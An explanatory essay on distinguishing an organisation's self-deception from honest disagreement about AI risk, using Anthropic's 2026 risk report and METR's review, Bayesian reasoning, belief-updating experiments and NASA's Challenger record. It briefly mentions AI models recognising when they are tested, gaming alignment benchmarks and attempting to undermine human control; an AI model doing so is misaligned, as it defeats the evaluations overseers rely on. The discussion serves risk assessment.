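# How to tell institutional self-deception from honest disagreement about AI risk

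## What it means for an institution to deceive itself

Self-deception is holding a belief against the available evidence because one wants it to be true. Philosophers have mostly studied it in individuals. Economists and psychologists have described something similar in companies and government agencies, where a group keeps acting on a comfortable belief while evidence against it accumulates in its own files. This has become a practical concern with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which test their own models and earn money from the ones they judge safe enough to release. When outsiders dispute such a judgement, it matters a good deal whether the company has deceived itself or reads uncertain evidence differently.

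Anthropic, one of these developers, assessed the dangers of its own models in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low. The company thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. It also listed ways it might be wrong, for instance that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

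METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined the section on AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The commentator Zvi wrote in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method and affirmed the low rating.

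So the real disagreement was partial. Suppose it had been wider, with informed outsiders rejecting the word "low" after looking at most of the same evidence. At least four explanations could account for that gap, and each would lead us to expect different things.

### Four ways to explain the gap

If the company is lying, its decision-makers believe the risk is higher than they publish. That belief should leave traces, such as a memo, a private warning, or a precaution nobody would pay for at the stated level of risk. *Organisational self-deception* (Zsámboki, 2024) borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's distinction between a group's lie and a group's "bullshit". A tobacco company is lying if its board thinks smoking is harmful but declares it safe. An oil company is bullshitting if it declares its dispersants harmless without caring whether they are, and a search of its files would probably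 show a lack of inquiry rather than a hidden belief.

The company may instead have made a plain error, such as misreading a result or extrapolating badly, for reasons unrelated to what it would like to be true. Over the years, errors of this sort should lead it sometimes to overrate the danger and sometimes to underrate it, and people should correct them fairly easily once someone points them out. But a flawed method can err in the same direction every time. If a test regularly fails to bring out what a model can do, everyone who relies on it will underrate the model, including people with no stake in the answer.

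Honest disagreement comes from different information, different priors (the probabilities people start from before they see the evidence) or different readings of the same evidence. AI risk leaves plenty of room for it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect good models or training that taught them to game the benchmarks. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. A disagreement that comes from different information should shrink when the company opens its files, but reviewers get different amounts of access. METR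 had extensive unpublished data for its November review, whereas Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked in October from Anthropic's internal report alone. A disagreement that comes from different priors may survive full disclosure, but each side should still be able to name a result that would change its mind.

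A self-deceived company sincerely believes its rating, although its own evidence points the other way. Its mistakes will probably favour the convenient answer, and its staff will probably look harder for flaws in bad news than in good and be somewhat uneasy about the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Ellen, a biology student who says she is doing well. Unlike a liar, she doesn't know her marks, because she never looks at her test results and hurries off when her teacher wants to discuss them.

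More than one of these explanations can be true of a large organisation at once. An executive may lie about one thing while an engineering team deceives itself about another. Error and honest disagreement also overlap, because when two parties contradict each other on a matter of fact, at least one of them is wrong, however honest they are. "Honest" describes how the parties reached their conclusions, so either side could be mistaken, and it may well be the outsiders.

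### A motive and a mishandling of evidence

The definition of self-deception is disputed. The traditional account models it on one person deceiving another, where the deceiver knows the truth and intentionally gets the other person to believe something false. This creates two paradoxes when the deceiver and the deceived are the same person. That person would have to believe something and its opposite at the same time, and would have to trick themselves while knowing about the trick.

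Alfred Mele's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, does not require self-deception to be intentional. On his account, a person enters self-deception if she acquires a false belief because a motive biased her treatment of the data, while the data she had favoured the opposite. He later added that she thinks there is a significant chance the opposite is true, and that she wrongly takes her belief to be the product of careful reflection. *A functional analysis of self deception* instead uses the test of whether the person's behaviour has the function of misleading her and helps to mislead her.

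Eric Funkhouser's minimal conception of self-deception includes only what the rival theories share. Zsámboki reports its two elements as irrationality in handling evidence and a motivational state, such as a desire or a fear, behind it. With so few conditions, the conception does not clearly separate self-deception from some similar states. Wishful thinking, in which people believe what they want without having to dismiss contrary evidence, nearly meets it. But the conception is useful for judging institutions because it does not require the belief to be false. An outsider who cannot say how dangerous a model is may still be able to say how a company treated its test results.

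Self-deception requires both a motive to reach a particular answer and poor weighing of the evidence. A company with an enormous financial interest in a reassuring answer has not deceived itself if it reaches that answer by weighing its evidence well. Motives are also easy to allege. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently answered a critic with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety. According to Zvi, Amodei remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every one of them.

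Motives don't always lead people towards comforting beliefs. Mele explains the selectiveness of self-deception by how much people mind being wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Josh loves a certain chocolate and demands strong proof before he will believe that exploited farmers produce it. If he had a job campaigning for fair trade, where eating tainted chocolate would destroy his credibility, much weaker evidence would alarm him. A developer that relies on its reputation for caution could be alarmed just as easily. So could its critics, since people can also deceive themselves into unwelcome beliefs, as a jealous husband does on scant evidence. Motivated reasoning, the general habit of handling evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, is not limited to companies.

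### Whose belief is it?

Saying that a company deceives itself can mean that many of its members do. Philosophers call this the summative sense, because the group's belief is a sum of its members' beliefs. On Roy Dings's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, self-deception becomes social only when each person uses the others to sustain it, as when someone shaken by a lecture on climate change seeks out friends who think the problem is overblown. If colleagues hide all the contrary evidence from someone, she merely holds a false belief and isn't deceiving herself. This is true of an employee who only ever sees the reassuring test results, even if she defends the company fervently.

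In the non-summative sense, the organisation itself is deceived, but its members need not be. The usual example is NASA, which could hold that the space shuttle's O-rings were safe even if most of its staff didn't think so. *Institutional self-deception*, a philosophy thesis from Rhodes University, makes the boldest version of this claim, that an institution can deceive itself without any individual inside it doing so.

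There is a decent case that an institution, and not only its members, can deceive itself. Organisations do take positions that few of their members hold; a university president can announce that the university believes the quarter system harms students when most people on campus don't believe it. Zsámboki describes a plausible mechanism for self-deception. A communications department puts only good results into its press releases, as such departments do. Somebody later uses the releases to write the annual performance report, and the leadership plans the next year on it. Each person has done an ordinary job, yet the organisation now acts on a belief that its own records contradict. If self-deception can arise this way, replacing the people would not cure it, which is why the Rhodes thesis emphasises structure and procedure.

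It is hard to say what an organisation believes. One popular view is that a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as its position. Lackey objects that a tobacco company's board that lies about smoking also jointly accepts that smoking is safe, so this view counts its lie as a belief. She proposes instead that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their grounds, added together, do not seriously conflict. Operative members are those whose role shapes what the group decides and says. By this standard, if an institution calls a model safe while its decision-makers all privately think it dangerous, the institution is lying or bullshitting rather than deceiving itself.

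Other philosophers tie a group's belief more closely to its members. Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, calls his account non-summative but requires a sufficient majority of members to hold the belief. Some deny that groups have minds at all. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) argues that Lackey's account may let groups escape the charge of lying and makes them peculiarly prone to lack self-knowledge. Zsámboki adds that a self-deceived group is likely to have conflicting grounds, which Lackey's coherence condition excludes. He would look instead at the group's dispositions, meaning whether it acts, reasons and reacts as if the thing were true. A company that publicly commits itself to sustainability but keeps choosing short-term profit has conflicting dispositions.

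To judge AI developers, it seems enough to look at the belief the organisation acts on. An institution deceives itself when it holds that belief through self-deception, whether or not most members share it. Identifiable people make a release decision using identifiable inputs, so one can ask whether a motive distorted their reasoning or the procedures that supplied their information. This leaves open the strongest claim, that an institution can deceive itself without any individual being at fault. But it does mean that a developer could be deceiving itself even if a few of its researchers are worried, or lying even if a few hundred are sincere.

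### How denial spreads

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Bénabou models a group of intelligent people who all ignore the same bad news, each for reasons that are sensible given their own position.

A group works on a joint project. Everyone first sees the same signal, which is good news with probability *q* and bad news otherwise. On bad news, each person either faces it or goes into denial, which means forgetting it, explaining it away or not thinking about it. Each then decides whether to put in effort, at a cost *c*. At the end everyone receives

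θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others],

where θ, the value of the project, is *H* if the news was good and a lower number *L* if it was bad. The quantity 1 − α measures how far each person's fate depends on the others. In the meantime people also live with their expectations. Hope is pleasant and dread is not, and a number *s* measures how much that counts.

Denial therefore buys hope at the price of wasted or harmful effort. Leaving out discounting over time, the net gain from denial is

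*s* × *r* × [(*H* − *L*) + (1 − α) × λ × *L*] − [*c* − (1 + *s*) × α × *L*] − *m*.

Here λ is the share of the others who acknowledge the bad news, *m* is the effort denial takes, and *r* is how much the person trusts the good news he remembers. In the main version of the model, a habitual denier knows his habit and trusts that memory less because of it, so *r* falls to *q*.

Whether other people's denial makes me more or less likely to deny bad news depends on the term with λ in it and on the sign of *L*. If *L* is positive, the others' effort still does some good even after bad news. Their blind optimism then improves my prospects, which makes the truth easier to bear and gives me less reason to deny it, so denial limits itself. Bénabou's examples are sports teams and banks that issue plain mortgages in a mild recession. If *L* is negative, pressing on after bad news does damage. The more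 my colleagues ignore the warning, the worse the reality I would have to face, and the more I want to deny it too. Bénabou calls this contagious denial the principle of Mutually Assured Delusion.

Some invented numbers make it concrete. Let *H* = 1, *L* = −1, *q* = 0.8, α = 0.2, *c* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.25, with *m* close to zero. If everyone else faces the facts, denial brings hope worth 0.30 and costs 0.35, so nobody starts. If everyone else is in denial, the hope is worth 0.40 and the cost is unchanged, so nobody stops. The same people with the same evidence and the same incentives can settle into either state. In general both states are possible, for some values of *s*, when

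(1 − *q*) × (*H* − *L*) < (1 − α) × (−*L*),

which is to say when the damage that deluded colleagues can do looms large enough. Worse news does not reliably break the spell, either. Where people's fates are closely tied, or their initial confidence was high, worse news can tip a realistic group into denial.

In the model's account of hierarchies, workers can lose their jobs if management misjudges the market, while management loses little if workers are too optimistic. People's attitudes to bad news depend most on those whose mistakes would hurt them most, so managers influence workers more than workers influence managers. When the imbalance is large enough, whether the manager is realistic or in denial depends on the manager alone, and the workers copy him; they have some influence on him only when both sides are in partial denial. An outsider who interviews twenty confident employees may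 therefore learn little more than what their boss believes.

Bénabou argues that the ventures most at risk of deceiving themselves use new and complex technology, are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and employ people who cannot easily leave. He was thinking of banks and Enron, but the description fits a frontier AI developer fairly well. He also argues that such groups should protect dissenters in advance, because once denial has set in, everyone may prefer not to listen, even though they would all have voted for the protection beforehand.

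The model assumes that everyone sees the same signal, which rules out herding, where people with different private information copy one another. Inside an AI company, test results may well reach some people and not others, and the model doesn't cover information lost through a mislaid memo or an over-edited summary. The model also assumes that people take pleasure in hopeful expectations and can manage what they remember, but Bénabou shows that this second assumption is unnecessary. In a variant, people have ordinary memories but would rather learn their fate later than sooner, and they choose whether to look at the signal. Ignorance then spreads when one person's ignorance adds to the risks that others bear.

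There is more theory than evidence about institutional self-deception. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. The most informative finding he cites is that mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and were slower to sell as prices fell. If they had been lying about the housing market, they probably wouldn't have risked their own money on it. They could still have been honestly mistaken, but that would leave unexplained why the error was worst among those with the most at stake.

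### Weighing a sign

Because outsiders cannot observe an institution's motives directly, they can instead collect markers. A marker is an observable sign that is more probable if the institution is deceiving itself than if it honestly disagrees. The marker's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second.

Suppose a sign appears in 60% of self-deceived institutions and 30% of those that honestly disagree. The sign is then twice as likely under self-deception (0.6 / 0.3 = 2), so observing it multiplies the prior odds of self-deception by 2. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1, moves to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of self-deception. A second sign of the same strength, if independent, raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

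An observer's initial estimate matters as much as the signs. Someone who starts with a 10% probability that an institution is deceiving itself reaches only 18% after one such sign and 31% after two, so two careful observers who agree about every sign can still disagree about the institution. The absence of a sign is also evidence. The sign in the example is absent from 40% of self-deceived institutions and 70% of honest ones, so an observer who starts at 50%, looks for it and doesn't find it should drop to 36%. Critics will therefore overstate their case if they report only the signs they found.

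Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the second sign repeats the first, as when two newspapers quote the same leaked memo, the figure stays at 67%. Most real cases fall between full independence and repetition. Suppose that, once the first sign is present, the second appears in 80% of self-deceived institutions and 70% of honest ones. Its ratio is then about 1.14, and the observer's estimate rises from 67% to 70%, rather than to the 80% that independent signs would give. Bénabou's hierarchy gives a reason to expect such overlap inside companies, because one leader's denial can produce many signs at once.

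Each ratio also compares only two hypotheses. A sign can double the odds of self-deception against honest disagreement without helping to separate self-deception from lying, if liars show it just as often. The percentages here are made up. Nobody has counted self-deceived institutions, and biased updating is hard to detect even in the laboratory, so in practice people argue about whether a ratio is well above 1, near 1 or below 1.

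Five markers of self-deception recur in disputes about AI developers. The first is asymmetric updating, in which an institution gives welcome evidence more weight than equally strong unwelcome evidence. The second is that its conclusions follow its incentives, so its risk estimates suit its interests. The third is resistance to external review, the examination of its evidence and reasoning by people it does not employ. The fourth is missing or shifting criteria, which means that it did not publish before a test which result would change its conclusion or decision, or that it changed the standard afterwards. The fifth is a private-public gap, a difference between what its members say among themselves and what it says in public.

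## Experiments on how people take good and bad news

Researchers have measured asymmetric updating more directly than the other four markers. In a typical experiment, people take a test, estimate the chance that they did well, get feedback of known reliability, and then estimate again. Because the experimenters set the reliability, they can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds by likelihood ratios, to calculate how far an unbiased person's estimate should move.

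### Feedback about ability

*The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011) reports experiments in which people received objective information about their own intelligence and beauty and were repeatedly asked where they thought they stood. After good news, people revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they largely ignored how strong the feedback was, their answers became far less predictable, and they did not want to hear more. In a neutral version of the task, the direction of the news made no difference.

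In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011), Mobius, Niederle and colleagues gave students a four-minute IQ quiz, then asked them to estimate the probability that they had scored in the top half. A computer then told each student "top" or "bottom" four times, and each message had a 75% chance of being right. A "top" message was three times as likely for a student in the top half as for one in the bottom half, so every message had a likelihood ratio of 3 in one direction or the other. The payment scheme gave students the best chance of a prize if they stated their true probabilities. Of the 1,058 students who finished, the main analysis covers the 656 who revised their estimate at least once and never in the wrong direction.

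These students changed their confidence far too little after any message, and less after bad news than after good. On a scale where 1 means using a message in full, good news got a weight of 0.370 and bad news 0.302. In effect, they treated a good message as if its ratio were 1.50 and a bad one as if it were 1.39. The plainest evidence comes from 224 students who happened to receive two messages of each kind. The messages cancelled out, so the students' confidence should have ended where it began, but it rose by 4.8 percentage points on average. Students who did well on the quiz favored good news about as much as those who did badly, so intelligence doesn't seem to protect against this. About 9% would have paid not to find out which half they were in.

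To see whether pride was the cause, the experimenters invited some students back a month later to repeat the exercise with a robot's score in place of their own. The students reacted about twice as strongly to news about the robot, so pride may well explain some of their weak reaction to news about themselves. It is less clear that pride explains why they reacted more to good news than to bad. Only 78 students finished the follow-up, and in the strictest analysis the experimenters could not establish this difference even for the students' own scores. When Mobius and colleagues relaxed the conditions to include students who had sometimes changed their estimates in the wrong direction, the students favoured good news about the robot as well.

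Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used more comparisons. His 326 participants at New York University estimated the chances of four events, one involving their own performance on a maths and verbal quiz, one involving historical temperatures, and two involving rolls of virtual dice. Some stood to win $80 if a particular event had happened. All participants then received three messages about each event, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. They gave more weight to messages that an event had not happened than to messages that it had, which is the opposite of what Mobius and colleagues found. This tendency was just as strong for dice rolls on which they had nothing at stake. If Coutts had compared only how people responded to news about their own quiz results and someone else's, he would have seen a difference and might have attributed it to ego.

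Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, tested good and bad news that had no bearing on people's self-image. He told people the starting probabilities of two possible states, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and paid some of them a larger bonus if a particular state turned out to be the true one. They didn't give more weight to news that they were likely to get the larger bonus. On average they updated close to Bayes' rule, and Barron found no sizeable subgroup of optimists. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, counts three studies in which people gave good news more weight and five that did not find this.

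The mixed experimental record weakens asymmetric updating as a marker of self-deception. People sometimes update asymmetrically even about dice, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show a motive. Using it as evidence against an AI developer requires a neutral comparison, such as how the same people treat equally strong evidence on a question where they have nothing to gain. Without that comparison, the marker's likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1.

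Some of the variation may depend on whether people expect to learn the truth. *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) cites work by Drobner in which the asymmetry was stronger when participants did not expect to find out the answer. A developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe may never find out whether its estimate was right, at least if no catastrophe happens.

The bias may also appear where evidence is open to interpretation. In Bolte and Fan's own experiment, participants received two messages about their performance on an IQ test, and the second might have been a copy of the first. People who got two good messages rated the chance that the messages were independent about 4 percentage points higher than people who got two bad ones. This difference disappeared when the messages had nothing to do with the participants' ability. Even in the main experiment, it was too small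 to noticeably change what people believed about their scores. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), in *Protecting the Ego*, found that people took less notice of bad news when it came as a grey sign with three dots than when a red sign told them they were in the bottom half. Evidence about AI risk is much more open to interpretation than the messages in either experiment.

### Why percentage points mislead

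Comparing the sizes of changes in an AI developer's risk estimates is a poor way to detect bias, although outsiders will naturally do it. Suppose several honest people disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous, and each sees either an alarming test with a likelihood ratio of 3 or an equally strong reassuring one.

| Probability of danger before the test | After an alarming test | After a reassuring test |
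|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% (up 15 points) | 3.6% (down 6.4 points) |
| 50% | 75% (up 25 points) | 25% (down 25 points) |
| 90% | 96.4% (up 6.4 points) | 75% (down 15 points) |

The person at 90% and the person at 10% treat the evidence identically, even though the first appears to prefer reassurance and the second appears to be easily frightened. The difference disappears if we measure belief in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by 3 always adds the logarithm of 3. Every move in the table is the same size on that scale, about 1.1.

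Developers tend to start from low estimates of danger, so the illusion usually works in their favour. A company that starts at 10% might drop to 3.6% after a reassuring test or rise to 16.4% after an alarming one. Both changes are 6.4 points, so the company looks fair, but it has treated the alarming test as if its likelihood ratio were about 1.8 instead of 3.

### A wish that looks like a prior

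Using log odds removes this illusion, but some motivated reasoning remains invisible even then. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models a person who wants to be accurate and also wants to reach a particular conclusion. After seeing a signal *s*, the person settles on the conclusion θ that maximises

log *f*(θ | *s*) + *v*(θ).

Here *f*(θ | *s*) is the probability that an honest reasoner with the same information would give to θ, and *v*(θ) measures how much the person would like θ to be true. By Bayes' rule, log *f*(θ | *s*) equals log *f*(*s* | θ) + log *f*(θ), minus a term that is the same for every θ. The person is therefore maximising

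log *f*(*s* | θ) + [log *f*(θ) + *v*(θ)].

The signal affects only the part outside the bracket. Inside it, the prior and the wish add up, so they affect the person's conclusions only through their total. Someone with no wish, but with a prior proportional to *f*(θ) × *e*^*v*(θ), would reach the same conclusion as this person after any signal.

Suppose a manager's honest prior that a model is dangerous would be 50%, but his wish for it to be safe divides the odds of danger by 9, so he starts at 10%. An alarming test with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves him to 25%, and an equally strong reassuring test moves him to 3.6%, just like the honest person in the first row of the table. If he sees four tests of each kind, he ends at 10% again, so these changes don't reveal his bias.

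Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves that every motivated reasoner of this kind has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an honest person who would hold identical beliefs after any signal. This remains true when people form beliefs about several things at once or receive many signals in sequence. So we can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how people with different loyalties respond to the same information. Showing that an honest person with a suitable prior would have behaved the same way doesn't clear a company either. If a critic complains that a developer hardly changed its estimates after an alarming result, and the developer replies that it had good reasons for confidence beforehand, its published estimates may not be enough to show who is right.

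Evidence about the prior from before the motive existed could help, such as estimates that researchers wrote down before they joined the company. However, people who were already optimistic may be the most likely to join.

### Discounting each alarm

Little's result applies to a wish of fixed strength. In Thaler's model, the motive affects how people process new information, as if each piece of news came with an extra signal in favour of the attractive answer, so the bias can accumulate.

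Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds and sees four alarming and four reassuring tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. An honest reasoner would end up back at 50%. This evaluator counts each reassuring test in full but finds some fault with each alarming one and treats its ratio as 1.73, which halves its weight in log odds. Her odds of danger fall to 1.73⁴ / 3⁴, or 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. After another four of each she is at 1.2%, whereas the manager with the fixed wish would still be at 10%. She is far more biased than the students Mobius and colleagues tested. With the students' weights, someone who started at 50% would be only about 57% confident after four good and four bad messages.

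To show that the evaluator is biased, though, critics have to know that the alarming results really deserved a ratio of 3. Outsiders might believe that each test flags 75% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones, which gives a ratio of 3 in either direction. The evaluator might reply that the test is oversensitive and flags 83% of dangerous models and 48% of safe ones. On her figures, a flag has a ratio of only 1.73 in favor of danger, while a pass still has a ratio of about 3 in favor of safety. A safe model would then fail about four tests in eight, as this one did, and 10% would be the right answer. Whether she is biased therefore depends on the test's false-alarm rate.

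Disputes about AI risk are often of this sort because, as Cotra noted, the methods of measurement are unsettled. If models can tell when someone is testing them, a pass means less than it seems to. A failure may also mean less if the test uses a situation that would never come up in practice. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, see the same difficulty in studies of climate opinion. Someone who dismisses a scientific report may be protecting a belief, or may want the truth but not trust scientists. Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence either way about how common motivated reasoning on climate change is.

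### Designs that get round the problem

Thaler avoids arguments about the strength of evidence by giving people messages from which an honest person would learn nothing. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, refugees and social mobility. For each question, they gave a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message that the true answer was above or below their number, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

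People had given their own median estimates, so they should have expected both the truthful source and the lying source to say "above" half the time. The message therefore gave them no evidence about which source had sent it, whatever their politics. Even so, people thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. People trusted messages on neutral questions less than messages that suited their party and more than messages that didn't.

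In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) vary the order in which people learn facts. An honest reasoner should reach the same view whichever of two facts comes first. But if one fact gives people a motive that changes how they read the other, the order will matter.

In the first study, Americans read reasons for or against a ballot proposition and learned which party's politicians supported it. Endorsements from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, which many researchers would take for bias. But it made no difference whether the endorsement came before or after the reasons, and a person who trusts her party's judgement can reasonably follow its advice. In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Those assigned to argue in favour were more likely to say they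 would vote for it than those assigned to argue against. The difference was about 7% among people who learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% among people who knew it from the start.

The contrast suggests that having to argue a case distorts people's reading of evidence more than party loyalty does. If this carries over to AI, it applies equally to staff who write the case for releasing a model and campaigners who write the case against. Order can affect people for other reasons, such as better memory for whatever comes first or last, but these would not easily explain why it mattered in only one of the two studies.

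Neither design can detect Little's fixed wish. In Thaler's experiment, the wish would already be part of the number people name. In an order test, it would add the same amount to the final belief whichever fact came first. The null result on party loyalty therefore shows that partisans read the reasons fairly, but it does not show whether they wanted their party to be right.

Researchers can also check whether past estimates moved, on average, in a predictable direction. An honest reasoner's estimates should not, because if she expected tomorrow's evidence to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it today. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and is about to run a test that flags 75% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones. There is a 30% chance of an alarm, which would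 raise her estimate to 25%, and a 70% chance of a pass, which would lower it to 3.6%. The probability-weighted average of the two is still 10%. An honest developer with a low estimate should therefore lower it most of the time, and a series of small reductions is suspicious only if the occasional large increase never comes.

The rule gives different results for the two kinds of bias. Suppose a company tests many systems, half of which are dangerous. The evaluator, who starts at 50% but discounts alarms, moves to 63% after an alarm or 25% after an all-clear. Her average after the first test is 44%, so her estimates predictably fall. The manager, who starts at 10% because of wishful thinking, moves to 25% or 3.6%. His average is 14%, so his estimates predictably rise. The rise shows that he started too low, but not whether the cause was a wish or an honest mistake.

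*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out a related test by the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. If *p* is the probability of danger, movement is the squared change in *p* and uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*). For an honest reasoner, movement on average equals the fall in uncertainty. In the example at 10%, both come to 0.0096. The test is useful in disputes about AI because nobody has to agree on how strong the evidence was. Researchers have begun to use such tests on AI systems. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a language model's starting belief predicts its later revisions.

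### Using published assessments

An outsider would need a developer's cooperation to run either experiment, because published reports contain no comparable data. For Thaler's experiment, the developer's staff would have to give a median estimate for a future measurement, such as how often a model attempts sabotage in a test. They would then judge whether a message about the result is true, knowing that its source may be lying. For an order test, the developer could let a randomly chosen half of its reviewers read the results before telling them whether they must argue for or against release.

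The test of predictable revisions is the only one that an outsider could apply to a company's successive published assessments, and it needs more data than companies usually provide. Companies would have to give probabilities instead of words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which Anthropic used in August 2026. Each series of estimates would have to cover the same model and the same harm, because a developer that adds safeguards should honestly expect its estimate to fall. The outsider would also need the estimates for models that the company held back. If a company publishes figures only once they are low enough for release, the record will show mostly declines, however fairly the company weighed each test.

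A long series of estimates about one model would not be enough, since honest people's estimates also drift towards the truth as they learn. The revisions have to be averaged over many separate questions. The evaluator who halves the weight of alarms first revises by about minus 6 points on average, but single revisions vary so much that the average would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 44 independent assessments. Few companies release that many models, and assessments of successive models by the same team with the same tests are hardly independent.

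Imprecise wording also makes the test of movement less reliable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both tests to AI agents, calculates that random error in each reported belief adds twice its variance to the measured movement at every step. Suppose a company puts the risk at 1% and its published figure typically differs from its real view by one percentage point. The error adds 0.0002 to each step, while an honest response to one of the tests above would produce only about 0.00013, so an outsider could mistake careless reporting for overreaction.

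Bolte and Fan's experiment suggests a check that doesn't require probabilities: reading a company's reports for how it counts repeated results. If five passes on similar tests appear as five reasons for confidence, while five failures appear as one known problem, the company is treating good news as more independent than bad. It may have a sound explanation, which would be easier to check if the company published how often it expects a test to flag safe and dangerous models, alongside any criteria it states before the test. A claimed false-alarm rate of 48% is much more credible if the company stated it before seeing the flags.

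## NASA's shuttle risk estimates and Exxon's climate forecasts

Because a company's published reports reveal so little, it helps to look at institutions whose private records later became public. NASA's became public after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and Exxon's in 2015, when journalists obtained the oil company's internal memos on climate change. People at both institutions had written down alarming things that the public did not hear. NASA's managers seem to have believed their own reassurances, but Exxon publicly cast doubt on conclusions that its scientists had already given its management.

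### Two estimates for one shuttle

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal had failed in one of its two booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

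Feynman compared these estimates with the record of other solid-fuel rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and very careful work might reduce the failure rate to a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

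NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of exactly two losses was about 24% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers', a likelihood ratio of roughly 260,000 in the engineers' favour. NASA changed the shuttle over those years, so the flights were not repeats of a single experiment, but no reasonable allowance for that would make the managers' figure plausible.

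Nobody had this evidence in January 1986, when the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' estimate was right, and was almost certain if the managers' was. It therefore favoured the managers, but only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 1.27. Finding out who was right required examining how close the successful flights had come to failing.

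Engineers also disagreed with one another. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and NASA management said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The two lowest estimates came from the manufacturer and management, both of which had a strong interest in the engine being safe. Management was also further from the test data than Marshall's engineers, so its optimism could reflect ignorance as well as interest.

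### How damage became acceptable

Each booster was built from steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed every joint. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch either ring.

In 1977, well before the first flight, a pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly at ignition, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, which managed the booster programme, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1979 his superior signed another memo by Ray, which objected to Thiokol's position even more strongly. The commission found no reply to it. Once the shuttle was flying, engineers could inspect the boosters that NASA recovered from the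 sea.

| Flight | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and kept flying |
| 15th, January 1985, at 53°F | Soot had passed first rings, and a second ring showed heat damage for the first time | Called the condition undesirable "but acceptable" |
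| 17th, April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second had lost 0.032 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
| 22nd to 24th, October 1985 to January 1986 | Damage on all three flights | Marked the problem "closed" five days before Challenger's launch, which NASA later called a clerical error |
| 25th, January 1986, at 31°F | A joint failed and Challenger was lost | |

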